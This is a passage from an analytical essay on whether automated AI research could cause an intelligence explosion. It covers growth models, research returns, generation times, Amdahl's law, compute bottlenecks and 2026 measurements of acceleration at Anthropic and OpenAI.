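The explosion can be far off even when r is above the threshold. The asymptote comes after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which is two years for r = 1.5, ten years for r = 1.1 and a hundred years for r = 1.01. After one year, A is 2.87 with r = 1.1 and 2.72 with r = 1, a difference that would be easy to miss with a rough measurement.

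The equation also shows when each speed-up arrives. The relative growth rate, meaning the percentage by which A rises per year, is proportional to A^(r − 1), so for r = 1.5 it rises with the square root of A. Progress becomes ten times faster when A reaches 100, after 1.8 years. It becomes 500 times faster when A reaches 250,000, about a day and a half before the asymptote. The equation therefore produces the speeds of the extreme version, but only shortly before the asymptote, where there is least reason to trust it.

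Growth of this kind has happened before. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the human population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology could feed more people. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, but the earlier pattern shows that ordinary causes can keep growth faster than exponential for a very long time.

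### Where the returns parameter comes from

The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which new ideas depend on the number of researchers, L, and on the level of technology already reached, A:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

The constant δ stands for the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.8, they make only 1.74 times as much, because some repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling the level of technology divides the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve by 1.41.

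With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress can't stay exponential. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the number of researchers has grown with the population.

AI changes this because better software increases the number of researchers directly. Let A measure how efficiently AI systems use compute, and suppose they can do all the research. A fixed amount of compute, C, then supports a workforce of L = CA, since doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies to run. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

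dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, a doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies progress by 1.74. Harder ideas divide it by 1.41. On balance the growth rate rises by 23%, and r is 1.3.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates how these effects compete with an imaginary research institute staffed by AI systems, each of which writes one paper a month. The institute starts with one system and needs two papers to double its efficiency, which takes two months. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take two and then four systems 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the whole endless series of doublings fits into eight months. Ideas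 get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

Even a fizzle can bring large gains if it starts fast enough. In another of Forethought's examples, software first doubles in a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. The example assumes a high starting speed, since Forethought estimated that software was doubling about every six months at the time.

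Some authors use r for the ratio λ/β instead. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, that ratio is 1.6, while the exponent is 1.3. Both exceed 1 under the same condition, so either can show whether growth runs away, but they aren't interchangeable when calculating how fast it does.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio in a worked example of full automation. It takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three areas of AI research, and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is odd in this model because it means extra researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and β falls in proportion, reaching the same speed takes about 23 months.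 In either case, a tenfold speed-up of AI research follows from ordinary compounding, provided that λ does exceed β and nothing else slows progress.

In this model, the workforce grows because the same kind of researcher becomes cheaper to run, not because any researcher becomes more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion". This helps a defender answer the charge of magic, since the argument requires no new level of intelligence once AI can do the research. But relying on numbers is also a weakness, because it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that some number of them would, if numbers could always replace ability.

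*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with more links, each of which can weaken it. Better algorithms have to make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems have to find better algorithms. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.7%. The strength of the loop is the product of the two, 0.56, which has to exceed the β used above. It does if β is 0.5, but if either link is half as strong, the product drops to 0.28 and growth slows down. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Good was wrong to think an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

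### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

A January 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued that machine design may be like chess. Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. Over more than thirty years, the best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If intelligence improves machine design the way computing power improves chess, intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, so it rises barely faster than a straight line.

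*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replies that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs improved exponentially. The chess record therefore doesn't support the idea of nearly linear growth, because the straight line depends on the scale. But this doesn't show that machine design has better returns. That depends on how much faster a better AI system improves the next one, and chess ratings don't measure this.

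An asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But some scales can reach infinity without an extraordinary improvement. For example, if engineers measure the average time a system works between mistakes, that time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its accuracy has only reached 100%. The same could happen to the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system could still lack other abilities, such as creativity.

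### Why the time for each round matters

In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. If the same equation continues to hold, progress becomes 500 times faster less than two months later, with software doubling every six and a half hours. The equation leaves out the time it takes to build a better system before that system can do better research.

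The philosopher Toby Ord examined it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, after first correcting another assumption. In the standard equation, any growth that outruns every exponential also has a vertical asymptote. Ord showed that this is a peculiarity of the formula A^r. Consider instead

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. A has to start above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and nothing would grow. If it starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. Ordinary exponential growth at the rate of the earlier example would have reached only 40. Yet A never becomes infinite on any date. The doublings take 8.3 months, 4.9 months, 3.5 months, 2.7 months and so on, and although they keep getting shorter, their sum has no limit. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time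 of the last, so the sum is finite.

This kind of growth could arise if having more colleagues made each researcher slightly more productive, with individual productivity rising as the logarithm of the number of researchers. The balance must be rather exact, and a little duplicated effort would upset it. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form of growth in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

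The delay between improvements matters more. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain went straight back into research. Real improvement comes in rounds, and the length of a round is the generation time. With r = 2 and A starting at 1, the continuous equation makes A infinite after exactly one year. If A instead rises by A² in a single step at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows very quickly but stays finite, because five years contain only five rounds.

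No gain, however large, can change this. To reach infinity by a given date, a system must complete infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the nth 12/n. About 83 rounds fit into five years, but infinitely many never fit into any finite time. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Solomonoff's story of computer designers whose speed keeps doubling follows this pattern. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the system can reach infinity even with shrinking gains, as long as their sum has no upper limit.

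Ord thought it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can complete some rounds of improvement within seconds by rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out if the model stayed the same. Better methods for pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, take months to yield gains, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

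If generation time reaches a floor and each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Ord therefore considered it plausible that progress would begin at the human pace, accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a steady machine pace, and finally level off. That steady pace could still be extremely fast. If every round makes AI 50% better, AI improves 2.25-fold per year with six-month rounds and 130-fold with one-month rounds. The last figure assumes that a one-month round achieves as much as a six-month round did, which becomes harder to believe as the time for training and testing shrinks.

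Growth could level off for several reasons. Intelligence itself may have limits, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict every chaotic process. Silicon chips, neural network algorithms, or data that lack information about some subjects may impose lower limits. The first system in the series may also have flaws that stop growth early. Ord saw no guarantee that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself, though discussions of the subject sometimes assume it would.

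These results make an explosion hard to recognise in advance. If AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth is faster than exponential, but it need not approach an asymptote. Whether an asymptote exists depends on the returns at all higher levels of intelligence, so measurements over a limited range cannot settle the question. A measured r above 1 is evidence for runaway growth, but knowing how far generation time can fall is at least as informative. Progress could be worryingly fast even without an asymptote, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

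### Amdahl's law and the work that stays slow

All these calculations assume that AI speeds up the whole of research. If some of the work stays slow, a formula from computer engineering gives the consequence. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a program that can use them. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

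1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90 hours of work in a 100-hour project are done 100 times faster, they shrink to 0.9 hours. The other 10 hours remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and is about 9.2 times faster overall. Even if the 90 hours took no time at all, the project would be only 10 times faster. An AI system that writes code a thousand times faster than a person therefore can't make research a thousand times faster if people still spend a tenth of the original hours on other work.

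The same limit can turn runaway growth into a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system that depends on two processes and can improve only one of them. If each accounts for half the cost of running the system, improving one can never cut the total cost by more than half. Early measurements might show accelerating progress, but progress would stall once the improved process is a negligible part of the cost. A process may also have a low limit of its own. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

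Amdahl's law does not rule out an explosion, because it assumes that the slow share of the work stays fixed. If AI takes over more kinds of work and the slow share shrinks from 10% to 1% and then 0.1%, the highest possible speed-up rises from 10-fold to 100-fold and then 1,000-fold. Tadepalli built this process into a model of AI research in which some tasks always remain for humans. An explosion is still possible in the model if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform.

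Gains in efficiency and gains in capability can't substitute for each other. If efficiency improves alone, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If capability improves alone, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, progress runs away only if every doubling of the general level of AI technology raises efficiency by more than 54% and, if no task can replace another, also automates more than 35% of the tasks that still need humans.

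The second condition is easier to meet if researchers can replace one kind of work with another. When code is abundant and judgement is scarce, they can use more code and less judgement, for instance by testing a hundred ideas instead of carefully choosing the best one. At Tadepalli's central value for the degree of replacement, removing about 16% of the remaining human tasks per doubling is enough. Automating 90% of tasks then caps research output at about 370 times what the human researchers could produce alone, compared with 10 times under Amdahl's law. But that central value came from an existing model of the economy, and Tadepalli's range also included no replacement at all. The tasks that AI takes over last may also be the ones that need better thinking, and if so, more copies of the same system would not remove them.

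### What each version of the claim needs

The three versions of the claim differ greatly in how much of the work can stay slow and how long each generation, or round of improvement, can take. The table shows the largest share of the work that can stay at its old pace, even if everything else takes no time. It also shows the longest a round can take, assuming that a round currently takes six months and that the percentage gain per round stays the same.

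| Speed-up | Largest share of work at the old pace | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 2 months |
| 10 times | 10% | 18 days |
| 500 times | 0.2% | 9 hours |

The modest version doesn't require a feedback loop, an r above 1, or AI that can think of things a human researcher could not. If AI makes three quarters of research work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes about three times faster. Larger gains per round would allow the rounds to be longer than in the table.

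Ordinary compounding can also produce the strong version, but only if more conditions hold. Reaching a tenfold speed-up in AI research within two years, as in the worked example, requires λ to exceed β and the slow share of the work to fall below 10%. Success in AI research must also carry over to the rest of technology, which it may not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could accelerate sharply at writing efficient code, where a computer can check the result, but much less in fields where progress depends on physical experiments.

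More useful AI raises economic output, which could pay for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) included this economic loop in a simple simulation. Full automation of software research, together with automation of only 5% of the work in other sectors, produced an asymptote within six years. Slow tasks did not prevent it if automation advanced fast enough. The simulation shows that familiar processes could produce growth on roughly the scale of the strong version, without any unknown process, if they were strong enough and reached most fields. It does not show that this will happen.

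In the extreme version, by contrast, twenty years of progress happen in two weeks. If AI improves by 50% every six months, twenty years of progress consist of 40 rounds, so a developer would have to design, train and test a better system every 8.4 hours. If there were instead only two rounds of a week each, every new system would have to be more than 3,300 times better than the one before.

Known methods could shorten the rounds somewhat. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, but that developers can improve an existing model without retraining it, and that more efficient training reaches a given capability sooner. Cutting three months to 8.4 hours would take a 260-fold gain in training speed, or about eight doublings, which is large but not absurd. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to shorten a training run can't use it again to make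 the model more capable, and the extreme version needs both at once, 40 times in a row. Ordinary compounding therefore does not yield the extreme version unless somebody can also explain how a whole round could take hours, or how a single round could bring a gain of several thousandfold.

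## Whether AI research meets that condition

Runaway progress requires λ (how much extra researchers help) to exceed β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). The share of the work that stays slow must also keep shrinking. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI research will meet these conditions for long enough to matter.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad objects to the assumption that a self-improving system's intelligence would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude above human level. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A short burst of rapid progress would not be enough to establish it.

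Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that maintaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that an AI system depends on many components, and the one hardest to improve limits the whole system. Thorstad also points out that transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. This last argument depends on the choice of scale, as the Elo ratings showed.

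The number of researchers rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. With λ set to 1, that makes β about 0.2. If the researchers had been AI systems running on those chips, every doubling would have roughly doubled their number, far more than the 15% needed. For the productivity of the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3, so each doubling takes eight times as many researchers as the last. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only the economy-wide β is high enough to stop this kind of feedback loop.

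There are also replies to the other arguments. Developers can automate a bottleneck or reduce how much they need of the scarce component. Atoms limit the size of transistors, but better software can run on existing chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses. None of this shows how fast anyone could approach that efficiency. Thorstad's demand for evidence remains fair, and it most weakens the extreme version of the speed-up claim. The claim that AI makes research two or three times faster is not extraordinary, so ordinary evidence could support it.

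### Estimates for software research

Economists estimate the returns to research by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew. If both grow steadily, the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β. For example, if a program's efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every 18 months, the ratio is 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1 for runaway growth. Economists can't estimate λ and β separately from steady growth, so this method can indicate whether progress would accelerate but not how quickly.

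Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied several statistical methods to this problem in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer chess, which has unusually good records, they estimated a ratio of about 0.8, too low for runaway growth. Their central estimates for some other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but with large uncertainty. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its data come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

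In Forethought's 2025 report on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth of research effort and judged that the ratio of the first to the second could well be above 1. In a follow-up that year, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for this ratio and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

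That range includes very different outcomes. Suppose λ is 1. At a ratio of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates, but gradually at first. At 3.6, each doubling takes 39% less time. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long as the last, and progress soon slows to a near halt.

More data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow the range much, because it is unclear what to count. Efficiency figures often leave out improvements in what a model can do after its main training, which makes the returns look too low. AI companies also acquired much more compute for experiments while they were hiring researchers. An estimate that counts only the researchers attributes the effect of the extra compute to them, which makes the returns look too high. This second error matters more in a software-only explosion, where the number of AI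 researchers rises but the supply of chips does not.

A ratio slightly below 1 for software would not settle the matter either, because the hardware and economic loops in the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues could make up the difference. But these loops involve chip factories and investment, so they support the strong version more than a prediction that everything happens within weeks.

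### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a few thousand people used before, most of them may have to wait. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ), which measures how far companies shift from one to the other when their relative price changes. With fixed compute, more labour can keep increasing output if σ is above 1, but output reaches a ceiling if σ is below 1.

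Suppose labour and compute start out equally important in the standard formula, and labour then increases a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Research output rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.6, but less than twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and the extra labour adds nothing.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assembled data on researchers, salaries and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and fitted two versions of the model to it. The first version gave a σ of 2.58, and the second gave −0.10, which is slightly below the theoretical minimum of zero and can be treated as zero in practice.

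The two versions give different results because they define the scarce resource differently. In the first, that resource is raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher, as they would if one could easily replace the other. In the second, it is experiments at close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Yet the companies didn't replace these experiments with researchers, which suggests they needed both.

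So the dispute is partly about whether AI researchers can usually tell from a small model if an idea will work in a large one. If they can, the first version is closer to the truth, and a large AI workforce could do a great deal with the chips it has. If many ideas have to be tried at full size, the second is closer. Research probably involves both kinds of idea. Data from four companies over a decade can't separate them well, and none of those companies had the abundance of cheap labour that an intelligence explosion would bring.

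One later disclosure slightly favours the more optimistic version. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. The less compute a leading model needs, the more full-sized experiments a company can run, but the disclosure doesn't show how many such experiments are needed.

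### A doubled pace at Anthropic

All these estimates are predictions of what automation would do. By late 2026, AI was already doing a substantial part of the work, so researchers could check whether the pace of progress had changed.

The most detailed attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From August to October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

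The published part of the measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested two possible reasons for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

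More compute is the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Growth in training compute at its old pace could still account for much of the underlying progress. The finding also doesn't cover the compute Anthropic uses to run AI agents that do research, and running such agents is one of the ordinary ways AI could speed up the work.

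METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the total acceleration was 1.4 times, the lower estimate, the same 80% gives a factor of about 1.3. AI mostly worked as an assistant at this stage and, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

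Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't add up to an equally faster company. METR had already criticised a similar survey for its small sample and its framing, in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Even if the figure of 12 is right, by Amdahl's formula a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, makes the whole only about twice as fast. The polls and the benchmark trend are therefore compatible if nearly half of what determines progress, such as waiting for experiments,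 has not sped up.

Another explanation involves no contribution from AI researchers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the faster improvement. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, so Anthropic may have received the same one-time boost late.

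The dates support this explanation more than METR's headline does. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, AI's contribution must have grown. If the boost from reasoning models also lasted, progress should have sped up a second time. nostalgebraist saw only one change of slope in the sparse public data. METR mentioned signs that some growth rates had risen further, but the public can't check them.

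The choice of benchmarks could also exaggerate the effect. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, and benchmarks contain many of these. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found no sign of it in one. That measure gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, unlike the conditions companies had been training them for. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI can complete in those companies' everyday work are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. AI could be less capable than forecast and still be improving faster, but Naam also finds that the length of tasks completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

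Much of the evidence that could settle these questions is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

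METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. That counts against Thorstad's argument in the short run. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in its final view.

### OpenAI's falling loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, so lower is better.

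The figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, but the fit leaves out its internal model, and the steeper line covers less than a year.

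The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or 0.06 per year. The recent pace is less than three times that average.

The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposed an ordinary explanation for the jump in *gw's Shortform*, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare compute. OpenAI's account is similar. Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He attributed a smaller part to automation, though AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of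 the most recent models.

A rough calculation supports this account by showing that a sudden drop can be the delayed result of steady work. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. Spread over the three and a half years since GPT-4, that is a factor of 2.8 per year, which is not unusual for AI. The rule comes from other kinds of text and ignores the minimum loss that no model can beat, so the estimate is only a guide.

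The measurement may also explain part of the curve's shape. thezvi reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and made the slow period look slower. Ord also worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. thezvi thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI had used only a small amount of text for the test.

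Even a real sevenfold change in loss would not mean that AI was becoming more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response from Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, illustrate the problem:

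| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5 scored much lower than o3 despite a clearly lower loss. In the 2026 data, conversely, OpenAI's loss departed sharply from its trend, but general capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s… kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

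### Is any of the gain unexplained?

The measured speeds support only the lower end of the modest version of the claim. A doubling at one company, on tasks that are easy to specify, is less than the threefold speed-up used earlier as an example. It is some evidence for a feedback loop, since AI probably caused part of it. At least one sceptical forecast was also too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a loop that doubles the pace once can still stop accelerating. Runaway growth would require the pace to keep rising after one-time gains, such as those from reasoning models, had ended.

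Neither measurement comes close to testing the strong version, which concerns technology as a whole. The sevenfold figure is closest to that version's tenfold threshold, but it describes one stage of training at a company recovering from a stall. The extreme version requires a speed-up about 250 times larger than the one METR found.

A magic process would produce gains that the known inputs don't explain, but ordinary progress can do so too. Economists who study growth routinely find an unexplained remainder when they subtract the effects of labour and capital, and AI researchers often estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as whatever compute doesn't explain. That remainder includes many small improvements that nobody has listed. A better sign of magic would be a remainder that grew suddenly at some level of capability, without more research, more compute or a new technique to account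 for it.

Nothing published fits that description. At OpenAI, research and compute are plausible causes of nearly all of the fall in loss. At Anthropic, the proposed causes are AI assistance, reasoning training and human research, though their shares are uncertain. The redactions leave a gap in what the public knows, but a cause withheld from the public may still be known to the company. McCandlish's fear of giving rivals a road map makes sense only if Anthropic has some idea of what is causing the speed-up and others could copy it.

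The abilities that came with better prediction are the most surprising part of the record. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and models with a loss below 0.8 showed abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that transformed those fields. Although these abilities came from familiar methods, they resembled a power that appears only past a threshold.

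Pachocki thinks something similar could happen to AI research itself, with an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. He points to the sudden change in mathematics and the long history of simple ideas that deep learning researchers overlooked for years, though he acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. He also expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the pace of 2026, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

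## Whether there are levels of intelligence above the human one

The abilities that appeared in OpenAI's models as their loss fell were surprising, but people can still check and use the results. Some defenders of the intelligence explosion expect more. They think minds come in levels, and that a mind on a higher level can do things no amount of lower-level thinking could achieve. If there is a level above the human one, a machine that reached it might speed up research in ways people would never find. Otherwise, any speed-up has to come from faster thinking, larger memories, more copies and better tools.

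In the strict sense, "no amount of thinking" means that the lower mind would fail even with unlimited time and paper. The phrase can also have a practical sense, that the lower mind would fail in any time it could really have, such as a lifetime. Evidence for a level in the practical sense is often not evidence for one in the strict sense.

### Chimpanzees and fast-thinking dogs

The usual case for levels of intelligence starts with chimpanzees. Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with them, as Yudkowsky noted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), yet only humans have walked on the Moon. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall compared the two species' success by population. About 100,000 chimpanzees were left, a number that human births could match in about eight hours. Hall also wrote that chimpanzees will never create an AI as intelligent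 as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. He thought a difference this large needs a qualitative explanation.

Much of the difference is cultural, however. People with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for most of their history, with tools far simpler than a rocket. But chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra, so a creature needs a certain kind of brain to benefit from human culture. This is good evidence that humans are a level above chimpanzees, at least in the practical sense.

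The step from chimpanzee to human is weaker evidence for another level above humans. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, the writer Richard Hanania suggests that debates about IQ have led people to imagine a single linear scale that runs across species and on to machines. Without such a scale, that step doesn't point to another one. The human case is also a poor model for a sudden explosion, because people had their new abilities for a very long time before they built the first city. An AI, however, would start with everything people have learned since then.

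Toby Walsh's example of a fast-thinking dog is about speed. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh adapted an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge to answer people who expect an intelligence explosion because computers are faster than brains and keep getting faster. He argued that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In a fuller version in Scroll.in, he added that the dog would still dream of chasing squirrels. Walsh also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

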